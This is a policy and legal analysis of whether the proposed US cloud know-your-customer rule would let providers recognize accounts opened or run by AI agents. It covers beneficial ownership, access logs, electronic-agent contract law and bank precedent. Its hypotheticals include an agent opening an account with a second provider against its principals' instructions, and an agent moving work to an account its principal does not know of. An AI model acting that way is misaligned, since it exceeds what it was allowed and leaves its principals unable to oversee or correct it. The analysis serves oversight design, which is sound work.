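# Whether cloud know-your-customer rules could recognize accounts operated by AI agents

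## Cloud accounts, identity checks and the proposed American rule

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. In its most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processing power, storage or networking and chooses what software to run on it. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest sellers, and many smaller firms rent out single servers for a few dollars a month. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business checks who a customer is, before or during their business relationship. Banks in the United States have had to do this for decades. American cloud providers have no general duty to do so, although sanctions law forbids them from serving certain people and companies.

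In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its terms fit accounts that people and organizations open and run. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task through many actions, with little or no human approval of each. Agents can now do much of the work of opening and running an account, which raises the question of whether a provider that followed the rule could recognize an account run by an agent.

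### What a cloud account is

A cloud account is primarily a commercial relationship in which the provider supplies computing, someone pays for it, and the provider's records link the payer to the computing. An individual or small firm typically opens an account by filling in a web form and accepting the terms, and can start a server within minutes. A large company negotiates a contract, pays by invoice and divides its use among dozens or hundreds of subaccounts for its departments and projects.

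What the provider learns about the customer along the way varies a good deal. When Commerce asked in 2021 what providers collected at sign-up, the replies described no uniform set of data, though most providers wanted an email address and a means of payment. That finding appears in the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). (The bureau is the part of Commerce that runs export controls.)

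Opening, paying for and administering a cloud account are separate jobs, often done by different people. For example, a translation company in Lisbon might rent American servers. The founder opened the account three years ago and may not have logged in since the first week. A bookkeeper manages the card that is charged, and an engineer, who may own no part of the company, decides which servers run.

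Software already does a large share of the work of administering cloud accounts. A person usually logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code on a phone. A program instead uses a key, a long secret string that it attaches to its requests or uses to sign them. Customers can also create service accounts, which are identities for programs within the customer's account. Each has its own permissions, so one may be allowed to read files and another to start and stop servers. When a request arrives, the provider's systems check that the key is valid and that the permissions cover the action, then carry it out and log it, without establishing who or what used the key.

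A person doesn't have to approve each purchase, either. If the Lisbon company's website gets busy, a scaling program can rent more servers and release them when traffic falls, and the provider charges the company's card at the end of the month. At the large providers, an authorized program can also create sub-accounts under an existing contract. Companies routinely did all this well before anyone built agents on language models.

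### What an AI agent adds

In ordinary automation, a person makes the decisions in advance. For example, someone at the company writes an instruction to add a server whenever processor load passes 70 percent, and the program does only that. An agent receives a goal, such as keeping the site fast for less than €2,000 a month, and works out the steps, even if no one at the company has thought of them. It may move the files to cheaper storage, rent a different kind of machine, or conclude that another provider offers better value and try to open an account there.

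An agent-run account is a cloud account that an AI agent opens, funds or administers for a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. These accounts range from ones where an engineer reads and approves each change to ones where a company gives the agent a payment card and a goal, then looks at the bill once a quarter.

A cloud provider has trouble telling whether an agent, a script or an engineer at a terminal started a server, because all three can send the same command with the same key. The three differ in how far the action is removed from a human decision, which an access log does not record.

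### How the American rule came about

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021). The emergency dates from 2015 and concerns cyberattacks from abroad.

The order responded to foreign attackers who were renting American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. Afterwards they could move quickly to replacement servers, so an investigator who had traced an attack to one machine might find that its user had already left. Foreign resellers made attackers harder to trace. These businesses hold cloud accounts to supply computing to others, and some kept no record of their customers, so American investigators could serve legal process on the provider and learn only the reseller's name.

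Order 13984 required Commerce to propose regulations under which American providers would verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts, and keep records of them. Commerce could exempt providers that followed good practice in deterring abuse. The order also authorized two "special measures" that ban accounts or impose conditions on them. One can cover foreign persons in a country from which a significant amount of abuse comes, and the other covers particular foreign persons with a pattern of abuse.

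The U.S. Department of Commerce began by requesting comment on 24 September 2021 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and received 21 replies. According to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but some thought this would be futile because capable attackers would get around it. Others wanted a risk-based approach, in which each provider fits its checks to its own products and customers, and most warned of the cost. Many hoped that following a list of best practices would exempt them from the identity checks, while some thought any exemption would defeat the order's purpose.

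On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It called for American cloud providers to report to Commerce when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. It also called for them to make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identities of foreign customers.

Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. The proposal centers on a customer identification program (CIP), a written plan for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identities. The term comes from banking, where American regulators have required such programs since the Patriot Act of 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), presented the proposal as carrying out Biden's AI order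 and his cybersecurity strategy, although the identity checks date back to Trump's 2021 order.

The proposal treats AI as something a customer might train. The preamble warns that foreign actors could rent large amounts of computing to build models that assist or automate their attacks, and the reporting duty is a response to that risk. The preamble's description of the threat does not cover an AI system that rents the computing itself.

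### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

No available official record shows that Commerce has finalized or withdrawn the proposal. Readers can look for it in government lists under regulatory identifier 0694-AJ35 and docket number DOC-2021-0007, but the lists contain only partial information.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from 18 March 2025. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) comes from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. On 19 July 2026 it had eight entries for Commerce, none of them for this rule (0694-AJ35), so no final version was under review that day. Commerce could still have been working on one, or have given up.

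Commerce's semiannual regulatory agenda is the natural place to look for a decision on the identity proposal, but published summaries of the agenda are selective. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) omits the proposal from its highlights of the spring 2025 agenda, which cover only rules at the proposed, final or completed stages. Its entry on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" is easy to mistake for the proposal but belongs to a separate series on the security of the technology supply chain. For the 2026 agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists seven withdrawals, none of them this proposal. That is weak evidence that the proposal has not been withdrawn, because the law firm's summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

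The bureau's silence doesn't mean much either. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls on chip exports, but it didn't formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. It did so in a separate export rule on remote access to advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

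The proposal is probably dormant, neither finalized nor formally withdrawn. If so, no American provider has to run the proposed identification program today, but the text is the most detailed statement of what Commerce might yet require. Commerce could still finalize the rule, though adding new duties specific to agents would probably require another round of public comment.

The legal basis is clearer. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Order 13984, which he issued himself, remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice dated 24 March, extends the underlying emergency for a year from 1 April and lists both orders, marking only 14110 as revoked. The emergency matters because both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president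 power over dealings with foreigners while a declared emergency lasts. The current emergency will lapse in the spring of 2027 unless the president renews it.

The revocation therefore took away part of the proposal's basis and left the rest:

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Order's status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by US providers on foreign customers | 13984, section 1 | In force |
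| Exemptions for providers that deter abuse well | 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Special measures against countries or persons | 13984, section 2 | In force |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers on their own customers | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Revoked |
| Reports on foreign training of large AI models | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Revoked |

The loss of the reseller provision matters more for identity checks, because anonymous resale was one of the abuses that prompted the effort. American providers would still have to identify foreign resellers, who are themselves foreign customers, and Commerce could use a special measure against a reseller whose services attackers keep using. Order 13984 also mentions verifying foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services, which might support a narrower version of the reseller provision. But the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers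 is gone, so Commerce would have to find another basis for that requirement or leave it out.

### Four meanings of recognizing an agent-run account

Suppose the Lisbon company now has an AI agent running its servers, and the provider wants to "recognize" the account as agent-operated. "Recognize" could mean four different things, and a check that achieves one may not help with the others.

*Tracing the owner* means linking the account to a person or organization that is legally responsible for it. The law needs this link because an agent cannot own a company, pay a fine or appear in court. If the provider has verified the names of the company and its owners, an investigator can find out whom to question. Order 13984 was designed for this kind of recognition, which does not require the provider to know about agents. The provider could have complete and accurate records on the Lisbon company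 without knowing that an agent had replaced the engineer.

*Flagging the agent* means noting that an AI agent operates the account, without necessarily knowing whose agent it is. For example, a provider might be fairly sure that software is making the decisions on an account but find that the registered name is false. The customer might declare the agent, or the provider might infer it from the pattern of activity. Inference is harder, since ordinary scripts also work at night, send commands rapidly and never mistype. A flag could still help a provider that wanted, say, a human contact or a spending limit for every such account.

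*Identifying the agent* means knowing which agent is acting and with what authority. At the Lisbon company, a particular agent running under the operations manager's instructions might be allowed to start and stop servers and spend up to €2,000 a month, but not to open accounts. One way to convey this is an agent credential, a digitally signed statement of which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The authority needs separate proof, because a provider could know which agent had requested 50 extra machines without knowing whether the company had allowed the purchase.

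*Noticing lost direction* means detecting that no person directs the agent any longer. A person directs an agent, in the sense that matters here, if he or she can change its goal or stop it, and follows its work closely enough to know when to. Direction can end undramatically. The manager who set up the agent leaves and nobody takes over, or the company stops trading while its card goes on working. It could also end because the agent moves its work to an account that its principal doesn't know about. (A stolen key is a different problem. Somebody is directing the agent then, but it is the wrong person.)

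Lost direction is the hardest of the four to detect because everything in the provider's file may still be accurate. The company may still be registered, its owners correctly identified, its card valid and the agent's credential current. A provider can trace the owner, flag the agent and record its authority at sign-up, but direction ends later, and the person who should report the change has stopped paying attention. A provider searching for such accounts would also find many harmless ones, such as a backup server that has run for two years without needing attention.

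## How the proposed rule would treat an account run by an agent

A company in Singapore makes scheduling software for clinics. Its two founders are its directors and only shareholders, holding 60 and 40 percent. They have given an AI agent a company card, a mailbox and access to the company's files, and told it to buy whatever computing the product needs. The agent picks an American cloud provider, fills in the sign-up form, accepts the terms, enters the card number and starts forty servers. Three weeks later it creates sub-accounts for testing, backups and customer data, still without either founder having seen the provider's website.

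If Commerce had finalized its proposal as written, the provider would have to identify the Singapore company because it is foreign. Once a provider had established that a customer was an American company with only American owners, the rule would no longer apply to that customer. A provider exempted because of its monitoring program could skip the checks. Section 7.301 of the proposal contains the definitions, 7.302 the identification program, 7.303 the duties concerning foreign resellers and 7.304 the reports to Commerce. The Singapore company bought directly and resells nothing, so 7.303 wouldn't affect it.

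### The company is the customer

The U.S. Department of Commerce defined a customer as any individual or entity who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. An individual is a natural person, and an entity is an organization such as a corporation, partnership, trust or joint venture. The Singapore company is therefore the customer. The agent can't be, even though it chose the provider and accepted the terms.

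Several agents working together probably wouldn't count as an entity, even though the definition also includes a "group" or "subgroup". The other terms in the definition describe ways people organize themselves, and a customer has to be able to make a contract, which software can't do in its own name.

The proposal defines an "AI system" as any software or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI, which is broad enough to cover the purchasing agent. But the customer provisions never use the term. The AI definitions belong to the part on training large models, and one of them covers models that could help evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

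The definition of a customer is harder to apply if the founders never authorized the purchase. Suppose they had told the agent to stay with the company's existing provider, but it opened an account with a second provider because the prices were better. Contract law, which the proposal does not address, would determine whether the company has a contract with the second provider. If there is no contract, the account has no customer as the proposal defines the term. The second provider could not tell, because it would have the same company name, card and mailbox either way.

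### New keys, sub-accounts and administrators

The proposed rule defines an account as a "formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person", with a record of the transactions. The identity checks apply mainly at the start of that relationship. If an agent starts forty servers or creates a new access key, those are transactions within the relationship, even if the agent gives the key to a second agent.

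The sub-accounts are harder to classify. The better reading is that they belong to the existing account, because the company has made no new contract and the provider is still supplying the same customer. However, each may have its own servers, permissions and bill, so a cautious provider could treat each as a separate relationship. A subsidiary that accepted the provider's terms in its own name would be a new customer, and if the agent rented a sub-account to one of the clinics, the company would probably have become a reseller.

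A change of administrator would not trigger a check either. Suppose an engineer had opened the account and the founders handed it to the agent a year later. The company, its shareholders and its card would be the same, so the provider would have nobody new to identify, just as if one engineer had replaced another. This is sensible for ordinary businesses, since staff come and go and an identity check each time would cost a lot and reveal little. But it also means the provider might not notice when an agent takes over from a person.

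### The information the provider must collect

Section 7.302 lists six kinds of information that a provider must, at a minimum, obtain from a foreign customer before opening an account. The agent could supply five of them from the company's files, and the provider's own systems would generate the sixth.

| Required item | What the agent would supply | What the provider would learn |
|---|---|---|
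| Name | The company's registered name and any trading names | Which company to look up |
| Address | The Singapore office, the country of incorporation and the places of use | Where to send a letter or a legal request |
| Means and source of payment | The company card number | That the card works, and whom to ask about it |
| Email address | The mailbox that the agent reads | That messages get an answer |
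| Telephone contact | The office number, or a number rented online | Very little, unless somebody calls it |
| Internet addresses used for access, with dates and times | Nothing, because the provider logs these itself | Where commands come from, and when |

The provider must also obtain the names of the company's beneficial owners, and the same kinds of information about any who are foreign. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Both founders qualify on their shares alone, so the provider would have to record their names even if they had nothing to do with the servers. Commerce left national identification numbers off the list of required information because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

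Section 7.302 does not require a human to fill in the form. If the company's files are accurate, the agent can copy the founders' names and addresses from them, and the provider gets the record that the drafters wanted.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, called the place-of-use item impractical because one customer may use a service from dozens of locations at once. An agent makes the place of use even harder to identify. The founders are in Singapore, but the AI model may run in a data center in Oregon, and the program that sends the commands may run in Frankfurt or on some of the forty servers it manages. "Singapore" is a defensible answer because the company is the user, but the provider still wouldn't know where the commands come from.

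Payment details connect the account to a card issuer, which may know more about the company than the provider does, but they don't show who decided to spend the money. The list also includes a virtual-currency wallet address. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out that attackers increasingly use prepaid cards and internet telephone numbers to hide their activity. That weakness exists with or without agents. The Commerce Department asked whether it should require email or payment verification of every prospective customer, and an agent with a working email account and payment card would pass both checks.

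The telephone number could be more useful than the table suggests. If the agent enters the office number and the provider's staff call it, they may reach a founder who has never heard of the account. They would then have learned more about the account from the call than they could from the rest of the file. Section 7.302 requires the provider to hold a number but does not require it to call that number.

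### The access log

The last item on the list relates most directly to the agent. The provider must record the internet protocol (IP) addresses "used for access or administration", with the date and time of each access or administrative action. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet. For the Singapore company, the log might list commands sent at all hours from a data center's address, but an ordinary script would leave the same pattern.

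Commerce tied this logging to "ongoing verification of such foreign person's ownership or control of such Account". The foreign person here is the company (or one of its founders). The drafters attached no procedure to the phrase, and a provider would most naturally use the log to look for stolen logins. An agent that has used the same address and key since the first day would give the provider no reason to suspect one. The phrase could also mean that the provider should keep checking that the company still controls the account, which is close to checking whether anyone still directs the agent, but that reading is probably too generous.

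The access record is also an odd fit for a list of things to obtain before the account opens, since nearly all the access comes afterwards. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) took the requirement to mean continuous logging and objected on legal grounds. It argued that the rule would require providers to operate a "pen register", a tool that records the addresses involved in communications, and that federal law forbids this without a court order. Providers already keep access logs for their own purposes, so the objection may be stronger against a federal duty to log than against the logging itself. If the objection succeeded, the customer file would lose the only required item that gains new information every time the agent acts.

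The minimum list of required information formally covers only foreign customers, but a provider first has to find out who is foreign. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) saw no way to do that without collecting personal information from every customer and beneficial owner. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud firms, made the same complaint. If they are right, agents buying cloud services for American companies would be asked for much the same information as agents buying for foreign customers.

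### Verifying the company

The provider has to verify the identities before it opens the account. It may choose to use documents, other methods or both. Its written program must list the documents it accepts and explain how it checks that they are valid, or describe the other methods. For the Singapore company, it might ask for a certificate of incorporation and copies of the founders' passports, or it might look the company up in a public register.

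The agent could do much of this by uploading the certificate and passport scans, if they are among the company's files. A provider that required a video call with each founder would involve a person, but one that accepted scans could also comply with the proposed rule if it had a sound way to tell real documents from false ones.

All this has to support a "reasonable belief" that the provider knows the true identity of each customer. Since the customer is the company, the provider's staff could know that an agent had filled in the form and still hold that belief. The agent's involvement gives them no reason to doubt that the company exists or that the founders own it. Commerce estimated that identification, verification and recordkeeping would together take an employee twenty minutes on average, which leaves little time to look into how a customer manages its servers.

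The proposed rule would also require a provider's program to address situations in which, based on its assessment of the risk, it will seek further information about individuals connected with an entity's account, "including signatories". In the Singapore case, the agent accepted the terms, so a provider that asked who had signed might get a founder's name or might learn that no person had signed.

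But this extra check applies only when the provider can't verify the company by its usual methods, or comes to doubt the company's identity while trying. The Singapore company has good papers, so the provider would never perform the check. It would apply mostly to businesses with poor papers, whether a person or an agent runs their servers.

### When verification fails

The program must also describe what the provider will do when it can't verify a customer, including when it will refuse to open an account, on what terms the customer may use an account while verification continues, when it will close the account, and what redress the customer has. The draft is slightly inconsistent, because it requires verification before an account is opened but also allows for use while verification continues. Commerce asked for comment on whether to permit this early access. BSA supported it, arguing that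 customers made to wait would go to foreign providers.

The terms of access before identity verification matter more when an agent runs the account. A person trying out a new provider might start one or two servers in the first hour. An agent with a deployment plan can start forty in minutes, and if the purpose is an attack, the attack may be over before the provider has checked the customer's identity. The proposal mentions restricted permissions and closer monitoring as possible terms. A cap on the number of servers until verification is complete would be consistent with these, and it would work equally well if the provider did not know whether the applicant was using an agent.

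Under section 7.304, the provider must report to Commerce how many accounts belong to foreign customers whose identity it hasn't verified. For each account, it must give the date it supplied the account, its plan and timetable for verification, and the date it will shut the account down if verification keeps failing. It must also describe how it will stop foreign persons who failed the check from opening new accounts.

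That last duty is tied to the foreign person. If the provider turned the Singapore company away, it should recognize the company on a second application, even if the agent sent it a minute later from a new email address. The provider would have no duty to recognize the same agent working for a different company, and nothing in the required file would help it do so.

### Records and changes after sign-up

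The provider must keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document it relied on, the methods and results of its other checks, and a record of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. It must hold these records for at least two years after the account is closed or last accessed. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days, arguing that stored personal information makes a provider a target for theft.

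An agent can extend the time a provider must keep an account's file, which would help investigators. The two-year retention period starts when a person stops logging in, but an agent that inspects its servers every few minutes restarts it each time. The provider therefore has to keep the file for as long as the agent is working and for two years after that.

In the proposal, Commerce also asked whether a foreign person who returns to an account after more than two years of inactivity should have to supply the identifying information again. Such a rule would not apply to an account run by an agent that its founders have forgotten, because the agent's use keeps the account active.

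While the account is open, the provider must require the customer to report any new beneficial owners, who then go through the same identification as the original ones. The provider must also check periodically that the customer's information is still accurate.

The proposed rule would require a customer to report a change in ownership, but not a change in who operates the account. If the founders sold 30 percent of the company to an investor in Jakarta who took no interest in its computing, the company would have to tell the provider. It would not have to report that the founders had stopped reading the agent's updates, or had replaced it with another agent that had ten times the budget. The periodic check might not reveal these changes either. If the provider just emails the customer to confirm its details, the agent can truthfully answer that the name, address and card are unchanged.

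### Six shareholders with equal stakes

The founders of the Singapore company are easy to name because each holds more than 25 percent. If six people owned the company equally instead, each would hold about 16.7 percent and none would qualify by ownership. The test applies to each individual, and the draft has no rule for combining the stakes of people who act together. An owner who controlled another's shares, perhaps through a voting agreement, would reach 33.3 percent and qualify. Otherwise, the provider could name someone only under the other half of the definition, "substantial control".

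If the six shareholders, who are also the directors, hired a general manager, she would be listed in the file as a beneficial owner because she exercises substantial control, even though she owns nothing. Now suppose they replace her with an AI agent that runs the whole business. It sets prices, pays suppliers and rents servers, while the six approve the annual accounts without reading them. The agent can't be listed, because a beneficial owner has to be an individual. So either the directors exercise substantial control or nobody does. The proposal doesn't define "substantial control", and the U.S. Department of Commerce specifically asked for comment on its meaning.

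This problem arises only when the agent runs nearly the entire company. If the agent only buys computing, the directors who manage the rest of the business clearly control the customer, even if they never think about servers. The definition of a beneficial owner concerns control over the customer, although some provisions refer loosely to the beneficial owners "of the Account", which might suggest looking for whoever controls the servers.

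There is a good case that the absent directors still qualify as beneficial owners. They can replace the agent, cancel the card or wind up the company, and people ordinarily consider a board to be in control even when it leaves everything to a manager. Section 7.302 also requires an entity to name its beneficial owners, which makes little sense if there may be none. And one purpose of the rule is to have records ready when law enforcement requests them. If delegation to software kept the directors out of those records, a company could hide its people just by installing an agent.

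One argument against finding that the directors have substantial control is that the definition covers someone who "exercises" it. Commerce could easily have written "has the power to exercise". The ownership test, by contrast, can be met by passively owning shares. The directors' power is also collective. Each has one vote, so dismissing the agent would take four of the six, and the control test again applies to individuals. On this view, none of the six has substantial control, even though together they could change everything.

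Commerce would probably adopt the broader reading, because the narrower one would leave a provider with no beneficial owner on file for the kind of company that an investigator would find hardest to understand. But the voting point is a difficulty, and a provider could defend either reading under the current draft. Commerce could settle the matter by adding one sentence, for example one that treats every director as a beneficial owner when nobody else qualifies.

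Even a clear definition would leave the provider dependent on what the customer told it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that a provider has no standard for deciding how many beneficial owners a company has unless it demands non-public ownership information every time, and no assurance that it may rely on the customer's answer. In the six-shareholder company, the agent would receive the provider's question about beneficial owners and might honestly reply that there are none. SIIA raised the further problem of deliberate concealment, for example through a third party.

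The manager's departure could still alert the provider. Section 7.302 requires notice only when a customer adds beneficial owners, but the reporting form in 7.304 requires the provider to describe how it requires notice of any change in ownership, including the removal of a beneficial owner. If the company reported that its only beneficial owner had left and named no successor, the provider would have a good reason to ask who was running the company. Commerce could improve 7.302 by adopting the wording of 7.304.

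### Room for agents in the existing text

The proposed text leaves a provider considerable room to check for agents. Its program must be "risk-based" and consider risks that include the methods customers use to open accounts. The provider could treat sign-up by software as a distinct method and require a director to confirm the application by telephone, or limit the account to five servers until a director did so.

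Another provider could decide that the method of sign-up made no difference, and it would probably comply too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the definition of "risk-based" lists factors without any standard for weighing them, so a provider can't tell how much checking is enough. Because civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, the coalition expected providers to err on the side of caution. Even so, cautious providers might not ask about agents. They would probably collect more of what the rule already mentions, such as identity documents and ownership records, before adding questions about software.

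There is also a limit to what providers can ask for as part of the identification program. In explaining the proposal, Commerce accepted that providers might require additional information necessary to verify a foreign person's identity. The name of a director who can confirm the application easily fits that description, but whether an agent will run the servers fits less well, because the answer does not help identify the company. A provider could still ask in its ordinary terms of service, but that would be its own commercial decision.

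The annual certification could also lead providers to consider agents. Each year a provider would have to attest that it has updated its program for changes in the "threat landscape", which includes technological factors. An honest review of recent technological change would be hard to complete without covering agents. However, the definition ties the review to forming a reasonable belief about the identity of account owners and beneficial owners, so the natural result would be better defenses against false documents. The review could still leave out agents that run properly documented accounts. BSA proposed dropping the annual certification and having providers report only significant changes to their programs, which would remove the yearly occasion to consider agents.

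Commerce would have some influence through inspections. It could examine a provider's program, recommend measures to reduce the risk of malicious use, and consider any failure to adopt them when assessing the provider's risk. If one provider found a good way to handle agents, Commerce could recommend it to others without amending the rule. A recommendation would be weaker than a written requirement, particularly if a provider argued that its program already met every item in section 7.302.

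Two questions that the U.S. Department of Commerce put to the public may offer the most direct route to recognizing accounts run by agents. The department asked whether providers should be able to verify customers by "digital or technology-based identification", and whether a reference to NIST Special Publication 800-63, the digital identity guidelines from Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, would help them.

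Suppose the final rule accepted digital identification, and the agent presented a credential signed by the Singapore company. The provider could use the signature as evidence of who the customer was, and in the process would learn about the agent and perhaps its spending limit. Commerce wouldn't have to redefine "customer", because the credential would be a new form of evidence about the company. Since Commerce asked about digital identification in 2024, it would also be better placed to act on the answers without another round of comment. However, the credential would be optional, and a company that preferred not to mention its agent could still send a certificate of incorporation.

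### What the provider would be able to recognize

Suppose that, a year after sign-up, some of the forty servers take part in an attack on a hospital. *Tracing the owner* would work well for the original company if the entries are true. Investigators could serve a request on the provider and get the company's name, address and card details, along with the names of two people who can be questioned. Voci objected that the whole program depends on attackers being truthful about who and where they are, and an agent will enter whatever identity its principal has given it. If the company had six equal shareholders, investigators would have the company's details but possibly no individual's name, and would have to start from what the company's registration showed.

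The proposed rule would do poorly at *flagging the agent*, because the required file has no place to record that an agent runs the account. An attentive employee might suspect it from the access log, but the provider wouldn't have to record or act on that suspicion unless it also cast doubt on the company's identity. Investigators would most likely learn about the agent from the founders.

The rule does not require the provider to identify the agent. If the company had two agents, one allowed to buy servers and the other only to read bills, and both used the same key, the provider's records would not distinguish between them or show what either was allowed to spend. A credential could identify the agent and its spending limit, if the company chose to present one.

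The rule would be weakest at detecting that no one is directing the agent anymore. If the founders fell out and left the agent running, the provider could complete its periodic check and annual certification without finding anything wrong.

The proposed rule would require each provider to give Commerce the name, title, email address and telephone number of a primary contact responsible for its identification program, and to notify Commerce when that person changes. The Singapore company would have no such duty toward its provider. A similar rule could require customers to name a person who can stop whatever runs the account, and to report when that person leaves. This requirement would be short, and it would apply equally whether an engineer, a script or an agent runs the account.

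## The view that identifying the legal customer is enough

After the attack on the hospital, the provider could lead investigators to the Singapore company and its founders, but not to the agent that had been running the servers. On one view, that doesn't matter, because an agent is a tool and somebody is legally responsible for what it does. On this view, the provider has done its part once it has identified whoever is responsible.

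The best argument for this view is that the founders can control the agent much better than the provider can. They chose it and wrote its instructions, and they can read its messages or cancel its card. The provider sees only commands that arrive with a valid key. If the founders expect to be held responsible for whatever the agent does, they have a reason to set a spending limit and to shut the agent down when it misbehaves. On this view, the provider only has to give the authorities a reliable way to find the founders.

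Under this view, Commerce also wouldn't have to decide when a scaling script that consults a language model becomes an agent, and a company would gain nothing by hiding an agent.

### Contracts made by software

American law already takes this approach when software makes contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (Justia), a contract can't lose its legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act's definition of the term (GovInfo) covers any program that starts an action without a person reviewing it at the time, which describes the Singapore company's purchasing agent well.

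The states' counterpart is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law for state legislatures from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. New York has a similar statute.

Suppose one of those states' laws governs the provider's terms, and the agent clicks "I accept" on a page neither founder has seen. An electronic signature requires a person who intends to sign, but the commissioners wrote in their official comments that this intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The founders' intention to buy computing when they gave the agent the card is therefore enough. Under section 14, a contract can form "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts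 General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of the section, contains the same words.

A court would still have to connect the click to the company. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the commissioners treated the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when it receives certain inventory data. The provider could prove the connection in any manner, including with passwords and keys. In this case, it could point to the company card, the mailbox and the bills the company had paid.

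The statutes bind the company once someone has shown that the agent was the company's. They don't help the provider find out which company that is, and the commissioners accepted that an anonymous click on a website might create no legal relationship. An identity check provides the missing identification, so the two bodies of law complement each other.

They fit less well when the software has real discretion. The commissioners' examples all involve machines that follow preset rules. The commissioners foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

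Another difficulty, according to Proskauer, is that "programing and use" may involve two parties with different aims, the developer who programs the agent and the founders who use it. If the developer had built the agent to favor one cloud provider, the choice of provider would reflect the developer's intention more than the founders'. Proskauer doubts that a small mismatch in aims would shift liability from the user to the developer, but expects harder questions if the mismatch is large. The user is responsible by default, and developers usually write their terms of service to keep it that way.

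### How banks treat companies, signers and software

The bank identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220, is the main precedent for checking only the customer. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the official online text, requires a bank to be able to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". A company must supply its name, a physical address and an identification number. A foreign company without a number can instead supply a government document certifying that it exists. The bank then verifies the company's identity through documents such as articles of incorporation, or by other means such as a public database.

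A bank's customer is the company that holds the account, not the treasurer who signs its checks. The bank has to obtain information about people with "authority or control over such account, including signatories" only if it can't verify the company in the usual ways. Commerce's cloud proposal has nearly the same limit, which is why the Singapore company's agent received no scrutiny when the company's documents were in order. In practice, banks keep lists of authorized signers anyway, because they need to know whose instructions to follow.

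Software that moves money gets even less attention. A payroll program can send a bank hundreds of payments overnight, when no one at the company is working. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on business payment orders, the bank can generally treat an order as the company's own if it followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank doesn't need to know whether a clerk or a program sent the order, and the same rule would apply to an AI agent with the same access.

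Banks can be this indifferent partly because every account has a legal person behind it from the start. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that in regulated finance, a software agent "cannot simply appear as a counterparty". Someone has to go through account opening and identity checks first. In decentralized finance, by contrast, software can hold a digital wallet and trade without an account at any institution.

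The bank rule even covers accounts opened for some groups that can't make contracts. Under the definition BankersOnline reproduces, an individual who opens an account for a club that is not a legal person is the customer. A similar cloud rule could treat whoever set up an agent as the customer when no company was responsible for it. That rule would fail only if an agent had opened the account entirely by itself, because there would be no individual to name.

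But bank regulators have never regarded identification as sufficient. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, warns that an identification program "standing alone, will not be sufficient" for a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. Commerce borrowed only part of this system for its cloud proposal. A bank's program should cover when to file a suspicious activity report if the bank can't verify a customer, whereas the corresponding part of the cloud proposal covers the customer's right to redress. Citing banking as proof that identification is enough leaves out the monitoring that goes with it.

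### What bank regulators said about agents in 2026

American bank regulators said much about AI in 2026 but little about agents acting for a bank's customers. In April the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their guidance on the risks of relying on models. The new guidance leaves out agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by July examiners from both agencies were nevertheless asking about AI in routine examinations, including its use in customer verification and whether banks had kill switches.

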